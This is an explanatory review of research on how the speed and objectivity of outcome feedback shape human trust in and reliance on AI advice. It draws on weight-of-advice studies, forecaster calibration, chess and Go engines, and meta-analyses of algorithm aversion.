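# How the speed and objectivity of feedback shape human reliance on AI

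## What trust, reliance and feedback mean

People ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems for advice on very different kinds of question, and how much they can later learn about the quality of that advice also varies. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a move in an online chess game, the likely cause of a pain in her side, and an opinion on a poem she has written. The chess game ends within the hour with a result neither player disputes. The pain may fade in a week, which would fit the chatbot's explanation and several others, or a doctor may find a year later that the cause was something else. She can get reactions to the poem from friends or a magazine, but no later event will settle whether the chatbot judged it well.

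Psychologists and computer scientists study how experience with the first sort of advice affects how people use the other two, and whether they rely on AI too much or too little. Much of their vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that an AI will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is whether the person accepts, adjusts or ignores the AI's output.

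*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automated machinery, defines trust a little more broadly, as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies by Raees and Papangelis (2026), points out that a person may also have to use a system despite having little trust in it.

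*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = .425 between participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The two are related, but much too weakly for a trust score to replace a record of what people did.

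A well-designed experiment records both trust and reliance. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials per task. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, participants in each trial saw an answer from the AI, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected the AI to be correct in future. The choice measures reliance, and the rating measures trust. Between the two, participants received outcome feedback, which the woman with the poem never gets. Outcome feedback is information, after a decision, about whether the advice was correct.

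### Too much, too little, or about right

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Lee and See give examples of both from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

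Calibrated reliance means relying on an AI when it is likely to be right, and not when it is likely to be wrong. Many researchers call this "appropriate reliance", but it is hard to define precisely. If an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, a user who accepts all its answers gets 90 right, which may be far more than she could manage alone, but she also accepts all ten errors. Raees and Papangelis regard this as mere compliance. They favour a stricter definition that requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

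The stricter definition also has a drawback, because it counts each of the ten bad answers as over-reliance even if nothing in them would have warned her and accepting everything was her best policy. So a study can report over-reliance on particular answers without showing that anyone behaved unreasonably. This is why the word "likely" matters in the definition of calibrated reliance. It ties the assessment to what the user could have known when she decided.

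Measurement often blurs these differences. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. Simply counting agreement also fails to separate people who took the advice from people who would have given the same answer without it, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

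### The weight of advice

Experimenters can get round that defect by asking twice. The participant gives an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. From these three numbers they compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, the AI advises 500 km, and she settles on 430 km. She has moved 30 km of the 100 km between her guess and the AI's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had kept her guess and 1 if she had adopted the AI's advice.

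*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 such results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39. It defined advice to include input from both other people and algorithms. It compares the average with a benchmark of 0.5, because the mean of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. By that benchmark, people give advice too little weight. But the benchmark suits an adviser who is about as good as the person advised, and Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a better adviser may deserve more than half the weight. If an AI plays chess far better than its user, its advice deserves nearly all the weight.

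An average weight of advice can mislead about individuals, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* warns, following earlier work by Soll and Larrick. If six people in ten ignore the advice and four adopt it outright, the average is 0.4, although nobody moved close to 40% of the way towards the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) avoids this problem by reporting both how often participants changed their answer at all and the weight of advice among those who did.

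*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio can also mislead when the advice is close to the first estimate. A participant who starts at 498 km, hears 500 and ends at 505 gets a weight of 3.5, though she probably just reconsidered on her own. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice. Researchers typically reset negative weights to zero, and Bailey and colleagues observe that this biases the average towards finding that people take advice.

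Experimenters can compute the weight of advice without knowing the right answer, which is its most useful property for comparing chess with poetry. They can calculate it as easily for a poem's score out of 100 as for an estimate of distance. But to call the result over-reliance or under-reliance, they need a reference standard, an answer that the scorers accept as correct, such as a biopsy result or a panel's verdict. Where informed people accept no such standard, experimenters have to judge reliance another way, such as by whether users reached their goals.

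### Speed and objectivity

Feedback speed is the time between acting on advice and learning how it turned out. An outcome is objective when informed people accept it as settling who was right, and contested when they still disagree about the result or the standard for judging it. Feedback can be fast or objective without being both, although "clear feedback" in everyday talk covers both.

| | Objective outcome | Contested outcome |
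|---|---|---|
| **Fast feedback** | A chess move: the game is soon over and both players accept the result | A joke told to an audience: people laugh or stay silent at once, but may still disagree about whether it was a good joke |
| **Slow feedback** | Cancer screening: a missed tumour may take years to show itself, but a biopsy then largely settles the matter | A novel's merit: readers and critics may still be arguing decades later |

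Feedback on cancer screening is largely but not entirely objective, because the doctors who examine a biopsy can disagree about a borderline case. The comedian gets feedback on a joke faster than the chess player does, but it is hard to interpret, since the audience may have laughed out of politeness and tomorrow's audience may not laugh at all.

Ibrahim and colleagues draw both distinctions but do not combine them. They contrast programming and factual questions, where users can check an answer against an established standard, with career guidance and relationship advice, where no clear benchmark exists. They also argue that researchers should look at outcomes immediately for factual tasks and perhaps days or weeks later for advice and planning.

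Results are hard to interpret when they mix questions whose answers are not yet known with questions that have no single answer. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, participants who had no informative details about the adviser moved 35% of the way towards advice on objective questions and 55% on questions that the analysis classed as "subjective or uncertain". This runs against the idea that people are wary of advice where there is no right answer, but the second class combines stock forecasts with ratings of service providers. A share price forecast can be checked on a known date, whereas a hotel rating never gets a definite answer. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show whether people relied on advice because the answer was not yet known or because there was no single answer.

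An objective outcome can also be a poor test of one piece of advice. The chess player may follow an excellent suggestion on move 20, blunder on move 35 and lose. She needs many games, or a way to check the suggested move itself, to learn much about the adviser.

### Feedback that never comes, or that nobody can trace

Two further failures do not fit in the table. In one, feedback never comes. For example, a doctor sends a patient home on an AI's advice, the patient moves to another city, and the doctor never hears whether the advice was sound. The outcome may have been objective, and somebody else may know it, but it cannot affect the doctor's trust in the AI.

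In other cases the outcome is known, but nobody can tell whether the advice caused it. The woman with the pain in her side rests for a week, as the chatbot suggested, and feels better, but she might have recovered anyway. Long conversations with a chatbot make this even harder to tell because, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, they contain no single recommendation that the user accepts or rejects. Over many turns, the chatbot's replies affect how the user frames the question and what words she uses, so by the end she cannot easily separate its contribution from her own.

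### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth proposed a general account of when people learn the right lessons from experience. In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the judgements responsible for them. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked environment is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever before the symptoms were plain. The physician felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and his predictions kept coming true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. He learned something false from outcomes that were objective and plentiful.

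In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) refined this idea by distinguishing the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which she applies what she has learned, and examining how well the information in the two matches. In their running example, a personnel manager uses a test to choose job candidates. The environment is kind if past and present candidates are alike, even when test scores predict performance only roughly, because the errors are random.

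The learning environment becomes wicked when the mismatch is systematic. The manager never sees how rejected candidates would have performed, so she gets feedback only on people with high scores. Or the people she selects do well because they get excellent mentors, but she can't trace their success to its cause and credits the test. The pool of applicants may also change without her noticing, so that her old results describe people who no longer apply.

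None of the cases in this scheme is defined by delay itself. Slow feedback could still be kind if it arrives reliably and circumstances stay the same in the meantime. With AI, they often change. A hospital that waits five years to learn how well a screening system performed may by then be using a different version, much like the manager whose applicants have changed.

Hogarth and colleagues wrote about human inference in general, but their distinction between learning and target settings also applies to the woman and her chatbot. Her chess games are a kind environment for learning how well the chatbot plays chess. If she uses what she learned there to decide how seriously to take its opinion of her poem, the learning setting is chess and the target setting is poetry, and she has no guarantee that they match. Hogarth and colleagues report that people often assume a match by default, partly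 because the assumption is mentally simple and partly because correcting for missing information is difficult even for someone who knows it is missing.

Bad experiences can also mislead people into relying on AI too little. In the "hot stove" effect, people avoid an option after an early bad result, so their bad impression never gets a chance to change. A user who gives up on a chatbot after one foolish answer will not find out whether it has improved.

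### Three views

Researchers have defended three broad views of how people come to rely on AI. The first is that people come to rely on an AI by seeing it succeed, so reliance grows most readily where results are quick and objective. The second is that people hold back where a task seems subjective, even if the AI does it well. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice, cites earlier work to this effect. The third is that trust carries over, so experience with an AI on one task raises or lowers trust and reliance on another. Biswas and colleagues found this carryover in people's beliefs about accuracy. These debates also use the terms algorithm aversion, a preference for human over algorithmic judgement, and algorithm appreciation, the reverse.

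All three views are consistent with the woman trusting the chatbot's chess after watching it win. They differ about the poem, including whether the twenty wins change what she does with the chatbot's opinion of it. The third view predicts that they will, and the second that they will change little. The first leaves this open, because it depends on what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is whether her trust attaches to one function of the system or to the system as a whole.

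When people hold back from relying on AI for contested tasks, their reason affects how much feedback should change their behaviour. If a comedian holds back because she hasn't seen results, hearing audiences laugh at an AI's jokes night after night should lead her to rely on it. If she holds back because she sees humour as a human matter, the laughter should make much less difference.

The views also differ on which mistake to expect. If people carry trust over from one task to another, they risk over-reliance whenever the AI is worse at the second task than at the first. If they hold back on a contested task, they risk under-reliance, but only if the AI's advice on that task is good. Informed people may disagree about whether advice on a poem's merit is good.

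## The case that quick, objective results earn trust

On the first of the three views, people come to rely on an AI by watching it succeed and fail. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI's advice is good or bad in a regular way, so some sign that the user can see in advance, such as the type of question, goes along with its being right or wrong.
2. The user finds out soon, and beyond dispute, whether each piece of advice was right, and this happens many times.
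3. People who get this kind of practice learn the signs.
4. They use the signs to decide when to take the AI's advice, so their reliance is calibrated.

By the same argument, people cannot learn the signs when results are late, missing or disputed, so their reliance will be poorly calibrated. Most of the support for the third step comes from research on how experts learn to trust their own judgement.

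### Regular environments and clear feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran experiments showing how often intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition served them well. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed, including about when experience gives a person real skill.

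Their first condition, which they call validity, is that the environment contains cues that reliably predict what happens next. A burning building probably gives some early sign that it is about to collapse, which a fire commander can learn to recognise. Public information about a company gives almost no indication of where its share price will go, because the price would already reflect it. A valid environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at finding favourable bets.

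The second condition is a chance to learn the cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Chess offers both. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which takes strong players about a decade of serious play. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a famous test in which masters and novices looked briefly at a chess position and then tried to recall it. Masters recalled positions from real games more accurately than novices did, but they had no such advantage when the pieces were placed at random, because random positions lack the regularities they had learned.

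Both works concern people's own judgement. Applying the conditions to an AI adviser means treating "is this advice right?" as the judgement the user is learning to make. There must then be a regular link between what the user can see of the advice and whether it is right. Even if chess were perfectly regular, a player could not learn to spot her engine's mistakes if its bad suggestions looked to her exactly like its good ones.

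It is also much easier to learn how often an adviser is right than when it is right. A user who sees an AI answer 90 of 100 questions correctly can estimate its accuracy at between 84% and 96%. But suppose all ten errors came from one type of question, which made up 15 of the 100. The AI is then wrong on two thirds of those questions and right on all the others, and its overall score will not help her tell when it is right unless she notices what the 15 have in common.

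Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which algorithms predicted better than human judges in 63 studies and worse in only 8. Most of these tasks were noisy, and the algorithms were often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. Prompt, accurate feedback would show a user one error after another, and she might well abandon such an algorithm even though it predicted better than she did. Results earn a good adviser the trust it deserves only if the user compares its errors with the ones she would have made herself.

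### Weather forecasters and physicians

The classic evidence for the importance of feedback is a comparison of weather forecasters and physicians. American forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that when they give an 80% chance of rain, it rains very close to 80% of the time, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025). It contrasts them with nine physicians who made more than 1,500 judgements about whether patients had pneumonia. When the physicians were 80% sure, they were right only about 20% of the time. (Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* gives what appears to be the same result with a confidence of 88%.) The Behavioural Insights Team attributes the difference to feedback rather than talent, since the forecasters made thousands of predictions and often learned the outcome within hours.

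The original research bears out the contrast but makes the explanation less certain. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from several American programmes that forecasters could produce reliable probabilities. An earlier experiment by the same two researchers is more informative about why. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 forecasters in St. Louis over one winter. The forecasters gave the chance of rain at particular rain gauges, and also the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges across the metropolitan area. If pᵢ is the probability of rain at gauge i, and a is the probability of rain somewhere in the area, then

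a ≥ the largest pᵢ

because rain at any gauge is also rain in the area. The area figure should be higher still whenever a shower might hit one gauge and miss another.

The forecasts for single points were quite reliable. The area forecasts were on average considerably too low, and they tended to be inconsistent with the same forecasters' other forecasts. The National Weather Service had been issuing point forecasts across the country since 1965, and it generally measured rain at one official gauge per area. So the forecasters had years of feedback on point forecasts and probably very little on area forecasts.

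Winkler and Murphy's experiment did not isolate feedback as the cause. Confusion over definitions may have contributed, since only 40.1% of almost 700 forecasters in a separate survey preferred the official meaning of a rain probability. The St. Louis forecasters, however, had the definitions printed on their response sheets. The experiment also made its comparison within one group of people, so it is better evidence about feedback than a comparison between meteorologists and doctors.

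The physicians had also apparently learned more than the headline figure suggests. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009), first published in 1981, confirms that they overestimated the probability of pneumonia. But they were sensitive to differences in how informative the symptoms were, and they seemed to use the base rate (how common the disease is among such patients) correctly.

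The doctors may have erred on the high side for reasons unrelated to feedback. Missing pneumonia is usually a worse mistake than treating a bad cough too seriously, so they have some reason to overestimate the risk. Doctors also rarely state numerical probabilities, which forecasters do routinely.

A chest X-ray can give doctors feedback on a pneumonia diagnosis within minutes, so the feedback isn't quite "slow", though without an X-ray it may never come. But an X-ray doesn't fully settle whether a patient has pneumonia. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) surveyed 585 American practitioners about four common clinical scenarios. According to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, attending physicians put the probability of pneumonia at 95% after a positive X-ray, whereas the evidence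 supported 46% to 65%. After a negative X-ray, they still put it at 50%, whereas the evidence supported 10% to 19%. Doctors who treat a quick X-ray result as final will therefore draw the wrong lesson from it.

Some professions get quick, undisputed results and are still badly calibrated. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a review of more than 100 studies in which sports commentators, doctors and stock analysts were consistently overconfident. Commentators learn the final score within hours, yet economists, who may wait months or years to learn whether a forecast was right, did better. Bridge players are nearly perfectly calibrated on matters within the game. They must bid for a number of tricks before they play the hand, and they are scored against that bid, whereas a commentator can make a vague prediction and forget it. The second step of the argument therefore needs an added condition,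 that the person commits to a judgement clear enough for the result to contradict it.

### How chess and Go players came to accept engines

Games meet this requirement as well as any activity does. Kahneman and Klein cite chess ratings, which are based on wins and losses against other rated players, as a rare case where a standardised measure shows how good an expert is. Chess engines can play under the same rules and be rated in the same way.

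Even so, chess players needed more than one result to accept engines. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ a year later. Nobody disputed the score, but Kasparov suspected that strong human players had helped the machine during the match. Few other players could examine Deep Blue, because it ran on special hardware and IBM soon retired it.

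When strong chess engines became available for home computers, ordinary players could test the engines' advice themselves instead of judging it by famous matches. By 2006, when the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, a player could enter a position from her own game, see what the engine recommended and play on against it to find out whether the recommendation worked.

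Go players changed their minds faster. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Some commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Within a couple of years, professionals were regularly playing openings they had learned from Go programs, including an early invasion of the corner that teachers had long discouraged. Teachers would have told a pupil who played these moves that they were wrong, but the programs' record of winning gave professionals a reason to reconsider them, much as the first view predicts.

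Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the expected win rate after each human move with the win rate after the program's own choice, which involved generating 58 billion alternative game patterns. The quality of human moves improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived. Players also made more moves not previously seen in the records, and these new moves were more closely associated with good decisions than in earlier decades.

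This is strong evidence that professionals changed how they played, but weaker evidence about trust. The study had no comparison group of professionals who never encountered AI, and it included no questions about what players believed. It also used an AI to score moves, so a player who memorised the openings the program rated highest would get a better score whether or not she won more games against people.

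*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares 749,190 moves by professional Go players with a strong Go program's own solutions. The moves come from before and after the program's public release, which first let professionals use such a program themselves. Move quality improved most in the early part of the game, where uncertainty is greatest. The final result is also the weakest evidence about an opening move, because perhaps two hundred moves follow it, so professionals seem to have learned most from the program about the moves that were hardest to judge by winning or losing.

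Chess computers were useful before they could beat the best players. The early machines became available to different players at different times, so Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, could compare players who had access with players who did not yet have it. The machines helped players improve by standing in for human training partners, who were scarce. They were an imperfect substitute because they did not make typical human mistakes, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes. These players learned a good deal from an AI without treating it as an authority. They practised against it and could see the result of each game for themselves.

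### The engine as its own referee

The Go studies point to a serious objection. Since the final result is a poor test of any one move, a player who wants to know where she went wrong runs the game through an engine, which may show that her winning chances fell from 55% to 40% on move 20. If the same engine also advises her, she cannot catch its mistakes. She will see her play agree with it more and more, even if it has a blind spot.

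*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually clear example. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers extracted ideas from it that human games did not seem to contain, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new ones. All four improved. The researchers counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so they showed that grandmasters can learn to think more like the program, but only assumed that this is desirable.

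Chess players have good grounds for trusting an engine's evaluations of single moves, because they can check the engine against outside evidence. The engine wins games, which it would not do if its evaluations were systematically bad. Players can also compare engines built by different teams. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, programmers have calculated the exact result of perfect play, which provides a standard independent of any engine's evaluation. Results over many games thus establish that the engine is strong, and players can then trust its quick feedback on individual moves.

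The second stage is of little use without the first. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. A student of hers would get immediate and perfectly clear corrections.

### Failures that a winning record can hide

Even a long record of wins can mislead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat it. Its main trick was to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The trick also worked against other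 strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

The weakness proved difficult to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against the attack and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the attacks researchers already knew about, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

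Simple arithmetic explains why players had not learned about the problem from millions of ordinary games. If one position in 50 exposes a weakness, a user has to see about 150 positions to have a 95% chance of seeing one that does. If only one in a million does, she will probably never see it. An opponent who knows the weakness can create such a position in nearly every game, so the program's past average is a very poor guide to how it will do against him.

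KataGo's advice is still almost as valuable for everyday purposes. A student who reviews normal games with it will rarely see such a ring, and professionals kept using Go programs. But a winning record supports trust only in conditions like those in which the program earned it, and a user may not know that conditions have changed, or may have stopped checking by then. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

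### Study and live decisions

Most of this evidence concerns professionals who study with engines between games, which differs from taking advice in the middle of a decision. Tournament rules forbid engine help during play, so professionals consult engines before and after the game, when they have hours to question a suggestion, try alternatives and discard it. During the game they must rely on what they have understood and remembered. A doctor with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and a patient in the room does not have that time, nor does someone asking a chatbot what to do tonight. The improvement that Shin and colleagues measured shows how well professionals absorbed the programs' ideas, but not how they would treat a recommendation during a game.

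Correspondence chess comes closer because its international federation allows players to use engines during games, so they must decide at each move whether to follow the engine. But they have days for each decision and a game can last more than a year, so the feedback is slow. Most top-level games also end in draws, from which players learn little about whether they were right to overrule their engines.

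A 2005 online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers to play at a faster pace. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov later credited their skill at directing their machines. This looks like calibrated reliance, since the engines of the time had weaknesses that an attentive user could learn to recognise, but one tournament is weak evidence.

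Human players can correct very little in what today's engines suggest. In nearly every position, a player does best to accept the suggestion, and she can do so successfully for years without learning to tell good advice from bad.

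## The case that people hold back from AI when a task seems subjective

On the second of the three views, people would trust a chatbot's opinion of a poem little more after it won twenty games of chess, even if it judged poems well, because they think judging poems is the wrong sort of work for a machine. The main evidence comes from *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), which tested whether people trust and use algorithms less on tasks that seem subjective, and whether describing the task differently changes this.

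### One task, two descriptions

Castelo and colleagues ran four online lab studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. They call a task objective if it involves quantifiable and measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests on opinion or intuition. They measured how objective a task seems to people, which may differ from whether it has an agreed result. Participants thought algorithms were better than human experts at data analysis and giving directions, which they saw as objective, but thought humans were better at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners, which they saw as subjective.

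For the first field study, the researchers bought four Facebook ads, each offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary of the research, reports that 2.1% of the people who saw the ad for the human dating adviser clicked on it, compared with 0.5% for the algorithmic one. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm.

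A fourfold difference is large, and clicks are real behaviour. But Facebook's software chooses which users see an ad, so the four ads may have reached different kinds of people. A click also shows interest in advice, not reliance on it. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out that millions of Americans use dating websites, which rely on algorithms to find potential partners, so any reluctance they feel about algorithmic matchmaking does not stop them from using it.

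Dating and finance differ in many ways besides objectivity, so the more informative experiments keep the task the same and change how people see it. In the second field study, both ads offered dating advice from an algorithm, but one added that "objective, quantifiable data" is the best way to choose whom to date. People were more likely to click on that ad, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the paper of the same name.

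In a lab study, participants forecast the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. The average reliance score was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The researchers also told some participants that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Among these participants, the scores were much closer, at 0.40 and 0.36.

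The second group relied on the algorithm about half as much as the first, although the outcome was equally objective under both descriptions. So people can hold back because a task sounds intuitive, even when its result will be indisputable. The experiment doesn't show what people do when there will never be a result.

Castelo and colleagues also recommend showing consumers evidence that an algorithm outperforms humans, which fits the first view, that results earn trust. But they warn that this may not be enough when the task seems subjective, because people are then less likely to believe the algorithm is superior even after seeing the evidence. This could be prejudice against machines, or it could be sensible doubt about the evidence. Someone who hears that an algorithm is "better" at recommending partners may reasonably wonder how anyone measured that.

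### Unpredictable outcomes and unusual patients

Subjective tasks are often hard to predict as well, and Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that unpredictability itself makes people less willing to use algorithms. According to Antoniou's (2025) summary of their work in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, people become less sensitive to errors as the errors grow. A forecast that is off by 5 seems much worse than a perfect one, but a forecast that is off by 30 seems barely worse than one that is off by 25. People who feel this way will take risks for a chance at a near-perfect answer.

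Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 9, while a human expert is exactly right half the time and off by 25 the other half. The expert's average error is larger, at 12.5. But if a client's displeasure equals the square root of the error, it is √9 = 3 every time with the algorithm and averages (0 + √25)/2 = 2.5 with the expert. She therefore prefers the expert, although she knows that the algorithm is more accurate on average.

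If this explanation is right, people should also avoid algorithms for outcomes that are objective but impossible to predict with certainty, such as next year's oil price. Quick feedback would not remove the preference, and might strengthen it by drawing attention to the errors.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, give a different reason. They found that patients worry AI will overlook what is unique about them, a fear the researchers call uniqueness neglect. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. A diagnosis usually has a right answer, so a patient with this worry may accept that the task is objective and still think the AI will get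 her case wrong.

People seem to make a similar exception for products they buy for pleasure. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020) describes research in which shoppers trusted AI more on practical qualities than on sensory ones, such as those of fragrances, food and wine. But when the AI assisted a human recommender, the pair did as well as a human alone. In both lines of research, people resist AI partly because it replaces a person, a reason that has little to do with whether the task has a right answer.

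### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Experiments on individual tasks have produced contradictory results. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of how popular a song would be and how attractive one person would find another. The two forecasts sound subjective, but both predict other people's reactions, which a researcher can check.

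Meta-analyses combine such results by converting each one to a common scale, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out individual responses are. A negative d means people responded less favourably to the AI than to the human. If d is −0.2 and responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the AI will be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people were indifferent.

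Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a mild aversion to AI, with an average d of −0.21. The average was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, people would rate the AI about 0.29 points lower on objective tasks and 0.39 lower on subjective ones. The estimates were −0.26 for investing and finance and −0.18 for entertainment and lifestyle, which is not the order the second view would suggest, though they are too imprecise to rank.

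Two other features of the studies had a larger effect: how well the AI was said to perform and whether the human was an expert. When researchers presented the AI as performing worse than the human, d was −0.53. It was −0.23 when they presented the two as equal and −0.11, not reliably different from zero, when they presented the AI as better. Participants preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but showed no preference between AI and people without expertise (0.01). Some of the aversion in this literature may therefore reflect respect for experts.

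The comparison between objective and subjective tasks is too imprecise to reject Castelo and colleagues' claim. Only 69 of the effects came from subjective tasks, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly less aversion on those tasks to about 0.23 more. Zehnle and colleagues also decided which tasks counted as subjective, whereas Castelo and colleagues were concerned with how participants saw a task. A participant who thinks predicting share prices is a matter of gut feeling would still count as facing an objective task.

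Only 67 of the 440 effects measured behaviour. The rest measured what people said they thought, felt or would do, which is only loosely related to reliance. The studies were published between 2002 and 2023, so few can have involved chatbots like the ones people now consult. In most of these experiments, participants gave a single reaction to a description, so they usually had no outcome feedback on either kind of task. The pooled comparison therefore tests whether people react to the kind of task, but not whether they react to missing results.

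### Capability and personal treatment

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a second meta-analysis, which proposes a different account of when people prefer AI. The researchers gathered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and had coders rate each situation on how capable AI seems at the task compared with humans and how much the task calls for personal treatment. They predicted that people would prefer AI only where it seems more capable and the task needs no personal treatment.

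Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, report several versions of the analysis. These are the values of d when they split the situations at the median rating on each question:

| | Low need for personalization | High need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived AI capability** | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| **Low perceived AI capability** | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred AI in only one of the four groups, as the researchers predicted. The signs of the effects stayed the same when the researchers removed eight outliers and when they dropped the weaker studies, although removing the outliers shrank the −0.70 effect to −0.47. Results varied a great deal between studies. Even in the group that preferred AI, the 80% prediction interval runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study there could quite possibly find aversion to AI.

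The article's examples show that this division is a poor match for the one between objective and contested outcomes. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales and for estimating the period of a painting, which is a question about art but has a correct answer. They resist it for recommending films and for diagnosing skin cancer, because both seem to need personal treatment. But the diagnosis has a largely objective outcome, while a film recommendation can be tested only by whether the viewer enjoys the film.

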